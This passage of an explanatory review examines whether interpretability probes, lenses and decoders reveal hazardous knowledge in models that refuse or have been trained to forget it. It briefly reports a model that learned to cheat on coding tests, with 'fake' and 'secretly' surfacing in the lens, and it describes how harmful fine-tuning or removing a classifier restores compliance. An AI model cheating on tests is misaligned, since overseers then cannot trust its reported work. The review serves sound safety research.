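If adding 0.1 to one number raises another by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in a second text, the two effects are 3 and 1, and the average is 2. The averaging removes what is peculiar to each text and leaves the words that a hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The lens then scores the vocabulary as usual:

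$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[J_\ell h_\ell]\, W_U$$

With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, this is the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question required the model to work out that a planet was Mars before giving its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "Mars" in the middle layers and then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" almost as soon as its readings became meaningful. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the Jacobian lens just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped its vector for the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. These results show that the lens's vectors affect what the model says, not just that a word can be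 decoded.

The paper doesn't appear to report readings on harmful requests that a model refuses. The nearest experiment used seven prompts that told a model to choose something and not reveal it yet. The chat model's eventual answer already ranked at or near the top of the lens output while the model was still processing the instruction, which typically didn't happen in the base model. A lens can therefore show an answer that a model is withholding. But these prompts told the model to choose an answer, and a refusing model may never work one out.

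Gurnee and colleagues also followed one model through several stages of training. It had learned to cheat on coding tests, and words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens when it began replying to ordinary coding requests. Later safety training made these words rarer but didn't remove them. However, the model still misbehaved on some coding tasks, so the words might only have reflected that behaviour. DANGERLENS instead compares copies of a model that behave nearly the same.

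### Counting words for harmful goals and means

Yang and colleagues fitted a separate Jacobian lens to each copy, using 1,000 general texts with no connection to safety. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Each copy replies to 800 dangerous requests, 100 for each of eight kinds of hazard.
2. The researchers save hidden states from every layer except the last, at the first word of the reply and at points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through it.
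3. They apply the lens to each state and keep the 20 highest-ranked words.
4. A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores each word from 1 to 3 for how concretely it relates to the harm in the request.
5. In a second pass, the judge assigns relevant words a role. A word can name a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, but it can also express recognition of the danger, a protective measure or harmless analysis, or have no clear role.

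The count for one list includes only words with the top relevance score that name a harmful goal or means:

$$C = \sum_{r=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[\text{relevance}_r = 3]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{role}_r \in \{\text{goal}, \text{means}\}]$$

For a request about hiding a camera in a neighbour's house, for example, "discreet" counts as a means. Yang and colleagues average the counts over the four points in the reply and over layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the network. They then subtract the direct copy's average from the exposed copy's to get the contrast.

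The judge is given only the request, its kind of hazard and one word. It isn't given the copy the word came from, the layer, the rank or the reply, so its labels can't be biased towards the result that the researchers expect. This also means that, for a given request, a word gets the same label in both copies and at every layer. The roles therefore describe how a word relates to a request. They can't establish whether "phishing", for example, came from the model recognising that the request describes a crime or from the start of an answer.

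Two annotators then checked the relevance scores on 700 pairs of request and word, one rating all of them and the other rating 100. They agreed on 94% of the shared pairs, under a rule that tolerates some difference between scores. Yang and colleagues don't spell out the rule, which matters because the scale has only three scores. If a difference of one counted as agreement, the annotators could disagree only when one gave the lowest score and the other gave the highest.

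The first annotator also confirmed the judge's top score for 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms. This is reassuring, although explicit terms are the easiest to judge. The count depends equally on the roles, which the audit didn't cover.

### Differences by size, hazard and depth

The table gives the contrasts, averaged over the three training runs. A positive number means the exposed copy had more harmful words per list of 20.

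| Hazard | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.025 | +0.193 | +0.071 |
| Self-harm | +0.020 | +0.103 | +0.149 |
| Exploitation | +0.045 | +0.106 | +0.139 |
| Privacy abuse | +0.099 | +0.143 | +0.111 |
| Cyber abuse | +0.101 | +0.183 | −0.066 |
| Economic wrongdoing | +0.168 | +0.070 | +0.134 |
| Deception | +0.109 | +0.022 | +0.083 |
| Abuse aimed at a group | +0.055 | +0.029 | −0.093 |
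| Average | +0.072 | +0.106 | +0.066 |

Of the 24 contrasts, 21 are positive, so the difference isn't limited to one kind of request. But it is small, since even the 4B average of 0.106 means about one extra harmful word in every nine or ten lists. The overall counts for each copy appear only in charts, so it is hard to say whether this is a large or small share of the harmful words that both copies show. The pattern across hazards also changes with model size. Cyber abuse, for example, has one of the largest gaps at 4B but a negative one at 7B.

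The gap starts near zero at the first layer. In the 4B model, it peaks near the middle layers at 0.255, or about one extra word in every four lists. At the other two sizes, it peaks closer to the output. The peak probably exaggerates the effect because it is the highest value among 39 layers. The averages in the table are more reliable because Yang and colleagues chose the range of layers after a pilot run, before they had the remaining results.

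Three training runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The charts include 95% intervals across runs for separate hazards and layers, but the paper prints none for the overall averages. If the contrasts from three runs have a standard deviation $s$, the interval is

$$\text{mean} \pm \frac{4.30\, s}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The paper gives the contrast from one of the three runs at each size (0.111 at 0.5B, 0.121 at 4B and 0.100 at 7B), so we can calculate the narrowest possible interval across runs. For the 0.5B average to be 0.072, the other two runs must average about 0.052. The interval is narrowest if those two runs are identical, which would make $s$ 0.034 and the interval about −0.01 to 0.16. At 7B, the narrowest possible interval is −0.01 to 0.14. The interval therefore includes zero at 0.5B and 7B, and only the 4B interval could exclude it.

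The effect may still be real, since three runs can rarely establish a small difference and the averages at all three sizes point in the same direction. But the narrower intervals that the paper prints, such as 0.049 to 0.198 for the 4B run, come from resampling prompts within a single run, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the models were retrained. At all three sizes, that single run had a larger contrast than the average.

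### Results with other lenses

Yang and colleagues used the same single runs to test how much the contrast depends on the lens. They kept the models and replies fixed and changed only how they turned hidden states into words.

| Reading | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy, 20 words | +0.111 | +0.121 | +0.100 |
| Same lens, top 10 words only | +0.063 | +0.072 | +0.057 |
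| Logit lens, 20 words | −0.006 | +0.052 | +0.035 |
| One Jacobian lens from the original model, 20 words | +0.136 | +0.302 | +0.242 |

With the older logit lens, the gap between the copies disappears in the smallest model (0.5B) and shrinks by more than half in the other two. So the finding depends partly on the lens, and there are two ways to explain why.

The logit lens may be worse than the Jacobian lens at reading the middle layers. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, it produced meaningless fragments at depths where the Jacobian lens still produced sensible words, though the two agreed closely near the output. The layers that Yang and colleagues average over start just before the middle of the network, so if the logit lens fails there, it would miss part of any real difference.

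Alternatively, the Jacobian lens may itself create a difference between the copies. Yang and colleagues computed each copy's lens from that copy's weights, which harmful training had changed. The same hidden state could therefore yield more harmful words through the exposed copy's lens than through the direct copy's. In that case, the contrast would come from the later layers and be little evidence about the hidden states being read.

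The shared lens answers this objection fairly well. Yang and colleagues fitted one lens to the original model, before either kind of training, and applied it to both copies. The contrast stayed positive at every size and more than doubled in the two larger models. It can't have come from a difference between Jacobians, because both copies were read with the same one. Each copy still used its own final rescaling and unembedding matrix, but that was also true with the logit lens, which found much smaller gaps.

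The larger gap may come from what safety training does to the later layers. A lens fitted to a refusing copy shows which words that copy's hidden states would tend to make it say. The original model had no safety training, so its lens might reveal content that a refusing copy's later layers no longer pass on to the output. Nobody has tested this explanation. A difference in fit seems less likely to explain the gap. The original model's lens may suit the direct copy better, because that copy has changed less from the original, but a poor fit would mostly add noise, which should make harmful words rarer in the exposed copy's lists.

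Other choices mattered less. Fitting three new lenses for each 4B copy on separate sets of texts gave contrasts of 0.117 to 0.123. Keeping only the top ten words preserved slightly more than half the gap, so the extra harmful words also appear near the top of the lists.

Differences in the replies could still explain some of the gap. Three of the four readings come from partway through a reply, where each copy has been processing its own earlier words. One copy might only apologize, while the other might explain which crime it won't assist. A lens would probably show more words for that crime in the second copy, even if both copies processed the request identically. None of these comparisons addresses the problem, because all the lenses in the table read hidden states from each copy's own reply. Feeding both copies the same refusal text would address it.

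### Harmful training a second time

Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on the same harmful examples and tracked how often they complied with HarmBench requests. Both copies soon complied far more often than before. At first, the exposed copy's compliance rose about 4 to 12 percentage points more than the direct copy's, depending on model size. With more training, this lead vanished at 4B but persisted at 7B. However, the early lead at 7B was smaller than the typical spread between runs.

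This test doesn't depend on a lens or a judge of individual words, and it provides good evidence that two models can refuse equally often yet differ in how easily further training undoes their refusals. But the difference could come from a habit of complying as easily as from harmful knowledge. The exposed copy had already been trained to give harmful replies, and it may relearn to give them quickly even if that earlier training added nothing to its knowledge of crime.

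If the word count measured the same trace, harmful behaviour should return faster where the gap in words is larger. The three model sizes rank in the same order on both measures, with 4B first and 7B last, but three items would match by chance one time in six. Yang and colleagues describe a finer test that compares the two measures across hazards and training runs, on 400 separate prompts, but they give no estimate from it.

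They also present six requests that an exposed 4B copy at first refused and later answered. In each case, a word that the lens showed during the refusal appeared in the later unsafe reply. For the hidden-camera request the word was "discreet", and for one about lying on a job application it was "misleading". The words appear in neither the requests nor the original refusals, so the lens wasn't just repeating the text. But the researchers chose these cases after checking that the word occurred in the later reply, and the lens produced 72 lists of 20 words for each request, so some match was likely. The cases therefore illustrate the idea but aren't successful predictions.

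### Associations, procedures and pretraining

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 animals, Gurnee and colleagues found nearly all of them among the lens's top words after the first few items, including animals the model hadn't reached. The lens was evidently showing the category. A request about stealing passwords could similarly bring up "phishing" and "credentials", even if neither word is in the request and the model hasn't started on an answer.

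Such words can also persist while a model writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy out an unrelated sentence after a prompt that merely mentioned a concept. On most trials the concept reached the top of the lens's ranking at some point in the copied text, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. A refusal is similar, since the model has just read about a crime and is now writing something else. We would therefore expect crime words in the lens even if the model had computed no part of the harmful answer.

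Comparing the paired copies solves part of this problem. Both receive the same request, so an association they share can't produce a gap. But the harmful training may have strengthened the association. After training on 1,000 replies full of words like "credentials", a model may connect such words more strongly with dangerous requests, which would raise the count even though the model might be no closer to having an answer ready. Yang and colleagues also tracked words for recognising danger and for protective measures. If the exposed copy had more of those too, its training probably made it more responsive to the whole subject. The paper doesn't report contrasts for these words.

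A relevant word in a Jacobian lens list doesn't show that the model has learned a harmful procedure. Among the six examples, "vulnerabilities" appeared in 13 of the 72 lists for its request and "credentials" in one, but someone who knows nothing about breaking into computers could supply either word. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens doesn't show how the words in a list relate to each other. The HarmBench results also can't show whether the exposed copy has more harmful knowledge than the direct one, because the classifier only labels whether a reply complies.

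The design also has a limit that no better lens would remove. Suppose the harmful words in a list come from three sources whose contributions simply add up: $a$ from the request, $b$ from knowledge acquired in pretraining and $e$ from the added harmful training. Then

$$\bar{C}_{\text{exposed}} - \bar{C}_{\text{direct}} = (a + b + e) - (a + b) = e$$

The subtraction that removes the effect of the request also removes everything that both copies retain from pretraining. The gap could therefore be 0.106 whether the model learned a great deal about dangerous subjects in pretraining or nothing.

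For a refusing chat model, $b$ is usually the quantity of interest, because its developers are unlikely to have trained it on 1,000 harmful replies first. The direct copy resembles such a model more closely than the exposed copy does, but its count mixes $b$ with $a$, and comparing the two copies can't separate them. Separating $a$ from $b$ would require a comparison model that understands the request equally well but lacks the hazardous knowledge.

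## Probing models trained to forget hazardous knowledge

Unlearned models are a harder test for probes than refusing models, because their developers claim that the knowledge is gone. A probe may miss knowledge the model still has, which gives false reassurance, or it may get the right answer from a model that has lost the knowledge, which raises a false alarm.

If unlearning works, it also supplies the comparison model that DANGERLENS lacked.

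### RMU and the WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the questions that much of this research uses. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them about knowledge that leads up to something dangerous or forms one component of it, and left out anything too sensitive to publish. The first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, reports 3,668, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues warn that a high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps.

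They also introduced an unlearning method, which later papers call RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains a model on hazardous and ordinary texts and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\,\|h_\ell(x) - t(x)\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\,\|h_\ell(x) - h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the hidden states of hazardous texts at layer $\ell$ to a target $t(x)$, and the second keeps those of ordinary texts where they were in the original model. Li and colleagues first set the target to the original hidden state plus a multiple of a vector from "expert" to "novice", computed from prompts such as "You are a novice at penetration testing". *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a later formula, in which the target is the same random vector for every hazardous text.

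On the chat model Zephyr-7B, the first version of the method lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model did much worse on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security.

A model could fail these questions and still contain the answers, so Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer of the unlearned models to predict the correct option. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and Li and colleagues concluded that the unlearning method doesn't "merely mask or hide" the information.

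This result is most informative in the last layers. The original model chooses between A, B, C and D using four rows of its unembedding matrix, which act as a linear probe on the last layer and are right 65.5% of the time on biology. If a trained probe does little better than chance there after unlearning, then unlearning must have changed that layer's activations.

A low probe score in early layers may not be caused by unlearning. Li and colleagues updated the weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. Below those layers, every hidden state is the same as in the original model, so a probe must give the same result before and after unlearning.

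Layer $\ell$ has a related problem in the first version of the method. The target there is the original hidden state plus a vector that doesn't depend on the question, and a linear probe can cancel this shift by changing its offset. If training reached the target exactly, a probe at that layer would do as well as one on the original model. To interpret a low score, one therefore needs the original model's score at the same layer.

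The probes also had few examples to learn from, about 640 (half of the 1,273 biology questions), while a hidden state in a model of this size has 4,096 dimensions. With about 640 test questions, the standard error at 25% accuracy is 1.7 points, so a score of 28% could be a weak trace of knowledge or luck.

Even in the last layers, the probes only test whether the model works out the right option while it processes the question. RMU changes the weights of only three layers to disrupt their hidden states. The other layers may still store the facts, just as the toxic value vectors survived in GPT-2, but the disrupted states may no longer trigger them. The probes can't distinguish facts that are stored but not triggered from facts that have been erased.

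### Chance-level scores with unchanged weights

Liu and colleagues built ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), a method that brings accuracy down to chance. A separate classifier decides whether a prompt concerns the subject to be forgotten. If so, ECO adds noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. The knowledge is certainly still in the model, because ECO doesn't change the weights.

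They choose the strength $\sigma$ of the noise so that some measure $m$ of the model's answers comes as close as possible to a target $\hat v$:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_\sigma \big|\, m(\sigma) - \hat v \,\big|$$

For multiple-choice questions, $\hat v$ can simply be the accuracy of guessing. The table compares ECO with RMU, in percent of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
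|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | None | 76.5 | 57.4 | 48.9 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | ECO | 23.2 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 74.7 |

RMU hardly affected accuracy on chemistry questions because Li and colleagues had decided not to unlearn chemistry. ECO does better than RMU on every reported measure for Zephyr-7B, but without ECO's classifier the model would again answer 64.2% of the biology questions correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the weights could run the model without the classifier.

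They also describe a linear probe that predicts the correct option from the model's output scores, and they count an accuracy of 25% as successful unlearning. But a probe applied to a corrupted run will do badly whatever the weights contain, because the model never receives a readable question. Its failure would therefore be little evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

Like ECO, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) works without changing the weights. It redirects hidden states while the model runs. This lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point.

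An early version of ECO's classifier had the same weakness as many harmfulness probes. Other researchers noticed that it relied on the subject named in the first line of the prompt rather than on the question. Liu and colleagues then trained a new classifier on prompts without that line.

### Decoders that turn hidden states into text

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that multiple-choice probes are too weak a test. A model fails a multiple-choice question as soon as something upsets the ranking of four letters, and its hidden states may still contain the answer in words. So they trained decoders to write the answer out:

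1. They take an unlearned model and attach a copy of its unembedding matrix to one layer. This copy is the decoder.
2. They train the decoder on 80% of the questions and answers that the model should have forgotten. For a question $q$ with answer tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, training minimises $-\sum_t \log P_W\big(a_t \mid h_\ell(q, a_{<t})\big)$, where $W$ is the decoder's matrix.
3. The decoder answers the remaining 20% of the questions, and the researchers compare its score with that of the model's ordinary answers.
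4. They repeat this for other layers.

Before any training, the decoder is close to a logit lens. The table shows the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Model | How they score an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Whether it implies the correct answer |
| MUSE-News | 100 news articles, and 100 questions about the news | LLaMA2-7B | Overlap with the correct text |
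| WMDP biology | The questions without their options | Zephyr-7B | Grade from a judge model |

On all three, the decoders recovered more information from the hidden layers of most unlearned models than the models' ordinary answers contained. On WMDP, the answers of models from three of the methods contained almost none, but the decoders still recovered a substantial amount. Reisizadeh and colleagues show the decoders' scores only in charts.

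RMU had brought multiple-choice accuracy down to 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for the competing method SimNPO and 42.5% for another, NPO, but the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. Reisizadeh and colleagues see this as evidence that Li and colleagues' linear probes missed retained knowledge. Part of the result follows from which layers RMU changes. If it changes only three, a decoder on any layer below them reads exactly the same hidden states as in the original model and recovers just as much.

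In one example from MUSE-News, the question is what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a decoder on layer 28 of each model produced 2005. The decoders are unlikely to have all guessed the year by chance, but they may have been trained to produce it. The paper doesn't say whether this question was in the 80% used to train the decoders or the 20% held out.

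The contrast between what the models' answers reveal and what their hidden layers contain is also weaker on some tasks than the paper suggests. On the questions about the news, the original model scored 63.7, and models trained with existing unlearning methods still scored between 38.7 and 53.4. On TOFU, the original scored only 26.7 and the unlearned models between 15.6 and 22.4. These models were still revealing the material in their answers, so finding it in their hidden layers is unsurprising. The contrast is clearer for the three methods on WMDP, and for the news articles, where three of the five existing methods reduced word-for-word copying to 0.3 or below.

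### Information that the output ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hidden states can contain an answer that never affects the output. A model with a vocabulary of two words, "2004" and "2005", and hidden states of two numbers is enough to show the idea. Let the scores for the two words be

$$\text{logit}_{2004} = h_1 + 3h_2, \qquad \text{logit}_{2005} = -h_1 + 3h_2$$

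Suppose $h_1$ is always 0.5, while $h_2$ is 2 if the true answer is 2005 and 0 if it is 2004. The scores are then 6.5 and 5.5 when $h_2$ is 2, and 0.5 and −0.5 when $h_2$ is 0. Only the difference between the scores affects the probabilities, and it is 1 both times, so the model outputs "2004" with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ whichever answer is true. Nobody could learn the true answer from the output, but a probe that reads $h_2$ would get it right every time.

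In a real model, $h_2$ becomes a direction $v$ in the last hidden state, and the unembedding matrix $W$ must change the scores of all words by nearly the same amount when the state moves along $v$. Reisizadeh and colleagues call $v$ $\varepsilon$-insensitive if no score departs from that common change by more than $\varepsilon$ per unit. Let $S$ be the meaning of the correct answer, $R$ the last hidden state, $Z$ the next word and $C$ the text so far. Under their assumptions,

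$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for answer $S$, $\tau^2$ is the variance of random noise along $v$, and $N$ is a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. If $\mu_S$ is normal with variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, the hidden state contains at least 1.16 bits of information about the answer, while the next word contains at most 0.0006 bits when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

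The two quantities aren't comparable as they stand, because only the second is conditional on the text so far. That text determines the hidden state, and the next word then depends only on the hidden state and random sampling. Given $C$, $Z$ therefore adds no information about the correct answer, so the second quantity is zero for every model, including one that answers every question correctly.

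This mistake is easy to fix, since the same proof also bounds $I(S;Z)$ without the condition. The assumptions are a bigger problem, because they require everything in the hidden state outside $v$ to be independent of the text so far, but most of what a hidden state contains comes from that text.

So the theorem, like the two-word model, shows that information can be hidden this way, but not that unlearning hides it. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report a value of $\varepsilon$ for any unlearned model. The theorem also concerns the last hidden state, while much of their evidence comes from earlier layers. Information at layer 28 might disappear in later layers even if the unembedding matrix has no insensitive direction.

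### What a decoder can learn from its training questions

The theorem's lower bound has another weakness, which matters more for the experiments. A hidden state contains the question, and a question reveals something about its answer. If someone asks in which year a party took place, the answer is a year. So even a model trained on no text about Paul O'Grady would have hidden states with some information about $S$.

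A decoder can add a great deal to that. LLaMA2-7B's unembedding matrix has 131 million weights (32,000 rows by 4,096 columns). For the questions about the news, Reisizadeh and colleagues train all of these weights on 80 short answers and test them on 20. The decoder can learn what such answers look like, including which names turn up often and which years are likely.

TOFU makes this even easier for the decoder. The 400 questions cover 20 authors, with 20 questions each, so a decoder trained on a random 80% sees about 16 questions per author. The answers to those 16 may mention the author's birthplace or genre, which can come up again in the other four. The author's name is in the question and therefore in the hidden state. The decoder can learn to connect the name with the birthplace even if the model has no such connection, much as Hewitt and Liang's larger probe learned the random tags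 assigned to each word.

To find out how much this contributes, someone would have to train the same decoder on a model that never had the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe no such control. They compare unlearned models with the original, which shows what the decoder recovers when the knowledge is present. If it recovers a score of $o$ from the original, $s$ from the unlearned model and $g$ from the model that never had the knowledge, a rough estimate of the share retained is

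$$\frac{s - g}{o - g}$$

In an invented example with $o = 60$ and $s = 50$, the unlearned model seems to retain 83% of the knowledge if $g$ is 0, 50% if $g$ is 40, and none if $g$ is 50. This example shows why how much the unlearned models kept can't be determined from the charts.

The paper's other measures show signs of this problem. One of them takes 64 replies to the same question and looks for the correct answer in any of them. On TOFU, the original model scored 84.3 and the model unlearned with RMU scored 96.7. Unlearning can't have added knowledge about invented authors, so part of the score must come from something else, such as lucky guesses. If each reply has a 2% chance of being right by luck, then

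$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$$

so 73% of the questions would get at least one correct reply from a model that has no knowledge of the authors.

The researchers also trained the unlearned models a little further on part of the forgotten material. Two of the models for MUSE-News then reproduced the articles more closely than the original model had, with scores of 73.2 and 78.9 compared with 56.3, so some of what they reproduced must have been newly learned. Their scores on questions about the news stayed below the original model's, so those scores don't clearly show new learning.

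Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method of their own, PARS, which trains a model against the decoders. Besides the usual terms for forgetting and retaining, its objective rewards a high decoder loss at a chosen set of layers $P$:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}} - \frac{\beta}{|P|} \sum_{\ell \in P} L^{(\ell)}_{\text{decoder}}$$

For the question about the stag party, the decoder on a PARS model produced nonsense about "Silicon Valley techies". So a decoder doesn't succeed on just any hidden states, which counts a little against the idea that it supplies all the answers itself. But a PARS model is a poor substitute for one that never had the knowledge, because training had made layer 28, among others, hard to decode. A decoder might fail there even if another tool could still read the answer.

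The PARS paper's introduction reports that PARS reduces leakage over 64 replies on TOFU by 82.7%, but its results table shows a fall from 84.3 to 73.7, or about 13%.

### Comparisons with models that lack the knowledge

A probe can get good results from a network that has learned nothing. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained probes on an image network with random weights. The random layers alone reduced the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used linear probes to try to read the state of the board from a model trained on moves in the game Othello. These probes did only marginally better than probes on a randomly initialised copy, which already did better than always guessing that a square is empty. Without the random copy for comparison, the researchers might have credited the trained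 model with information that was already in the list of moves.

A network with random weights is too weak a comparison for hazardous knowledge because it can't interpret the question. Probing it would show what information from the input survives in its activations, but not what a competent reader could infer from that input.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. When tested on how it continued passages from that world, this version had shown 77% less familiarity with the books than the original model. Lynch and colleagues then trained linear probes on both models to choose the right answer to two-option trivia questions, using 1,239 questions that GPT-4 had helped write.

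When the wrong option was easy to rule out, the probes did equally well on both models, and better than the original model's own answers. They did slightly but noticeably better on the original model when the wrong option was plausible and related to Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues conclude that the unlearned model represents the knowledge about as well as the original.

That may be right, but the scores on the easy questions could also be equal because the probes picked up clues in the answer options. A question about a spell has an obvious answer if only one option sounds like magic. Unlearning wouldn't affect such clues, so the scores would match however much one model had forgotten. The two models did score differently on the hard questions, which offer fewer clues. Probing a model that had never read anything about Harry Potter would show how much the clues raise the scores, though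 such a model would be hard to find.

A similar baseline would help with *LUMOS* (2026), which trains a probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones and measures retained knowledge by the probe's average score on the correct ones. The incorrect answers come from the model's own replies where possible. If these differ in style from the correct answers, the probe could give the correct ones high scores even if the model doesn't encode which answers are true.

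TOFU provides the comparison these studies need because its authors are invented and so cannot appear in any model's pretraining data. To evaluate ECO, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 90% of the TOFU data, leaving out the authors that the other models had to forget. The table shows this copy's scores on questions about those authors. Overlap is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. The last column is the average probability the model gives each token of the correct answer.

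| Model | Overlap with correct answer | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Never trained on these authors | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Trained to reply "I don't know" | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| ECO, setting parts of the prompt vectors to zero | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The model without the knowledge still gets an overlap of 0.40, presumably because answers repeat words from the question and follow a common pattern. Anyone who expected zero would have wrongly concluded that the model had the knowledge.

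The third row is good evidence of knowledge behind a refusal. This model's replies have almost nothing in common with the correct answers, but it gives those answers nearly as much probability as the model that learned them openly. Guessing can't explain this, because the model that was never trained on the authors gives them only 0.15. The test needed no probe, and it involved no additional training that could have supplied the answers. This is a favourable setting, though, because the model had only recently learned these facts through fine-tuning. Hazardous knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

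NPO overshoots by making the correct answers less probable than they are in a model that never saw them, which suggests that the NPO model has learned to avoid them specifically. ECO comes closest to the model without the knowledge. On a third measure, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, a statistical test found no difference between ECO and that model ($p = 0.97$). Yet the weights used with ECO still contain everything the original model learned. Comparing outputs with those of a model that lacks the knowledge therefore helps avoid wrongly concluding that knowledge remains, but it can't establish that the knowledge is gone.

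Reisizadeh and colleagues could use the same kind of model for their decoders. They would fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the other 90% of the authors, train a decoder on that model with the same 320 questions, and count how many of the remaining 80 the decoder answers.

WMDP is harder because models learn hazardous knowledge in pretraining, so nobody can produce a model without it by leaving out some fine-tuning data. Liu and colleagues assume that a linear probe on such a model would score at chance, but they don't test it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect more. Its researchers examined 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them don't concern dangerous knowledge. A model that had lost only the dangerous part could still answer those 20 as well as before. For Gemma 2 9B, which started at 58%, the expected score is then

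$$\frac{0.25 \cdot 108 + 0.58 \cdot 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 42.9%, gives about 28%, so a probe that scores 28% on these questions might have found only what a safe model should know. Li and colleagues lowered the model's score to 24.9%, which may mean that their method also removed some harmless knowledge.

Models pretrained on filtered data, like those studied in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), can provide a better comparison. Such a model can learn enough language and general science to understand a WMDP question without having read the hazardous texts. An informative experiment would train the same decoder on this model, on a twin pretrained on unfiltered data, and on the twin after unlearning. Anything the decoder recovers from the filtered model would have to come from the question, general biology, texts the filter missed, or the decoder's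 own training. This experiment is expensive because it requires pretraining the model twice.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) train an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that nobody could guess from the first group. If the model gets the others right, the new training can't have taught it those facts. A decoder could be tested in the same way, for example by training it on questions about the birthdays of 16 out of 20 invented authors and then asking about the other four. If the dates were drawn at random, nobody could work out the remaining birthdays from the training questions, so a correct date would have to come from the model being probed or from a very lucky guess.
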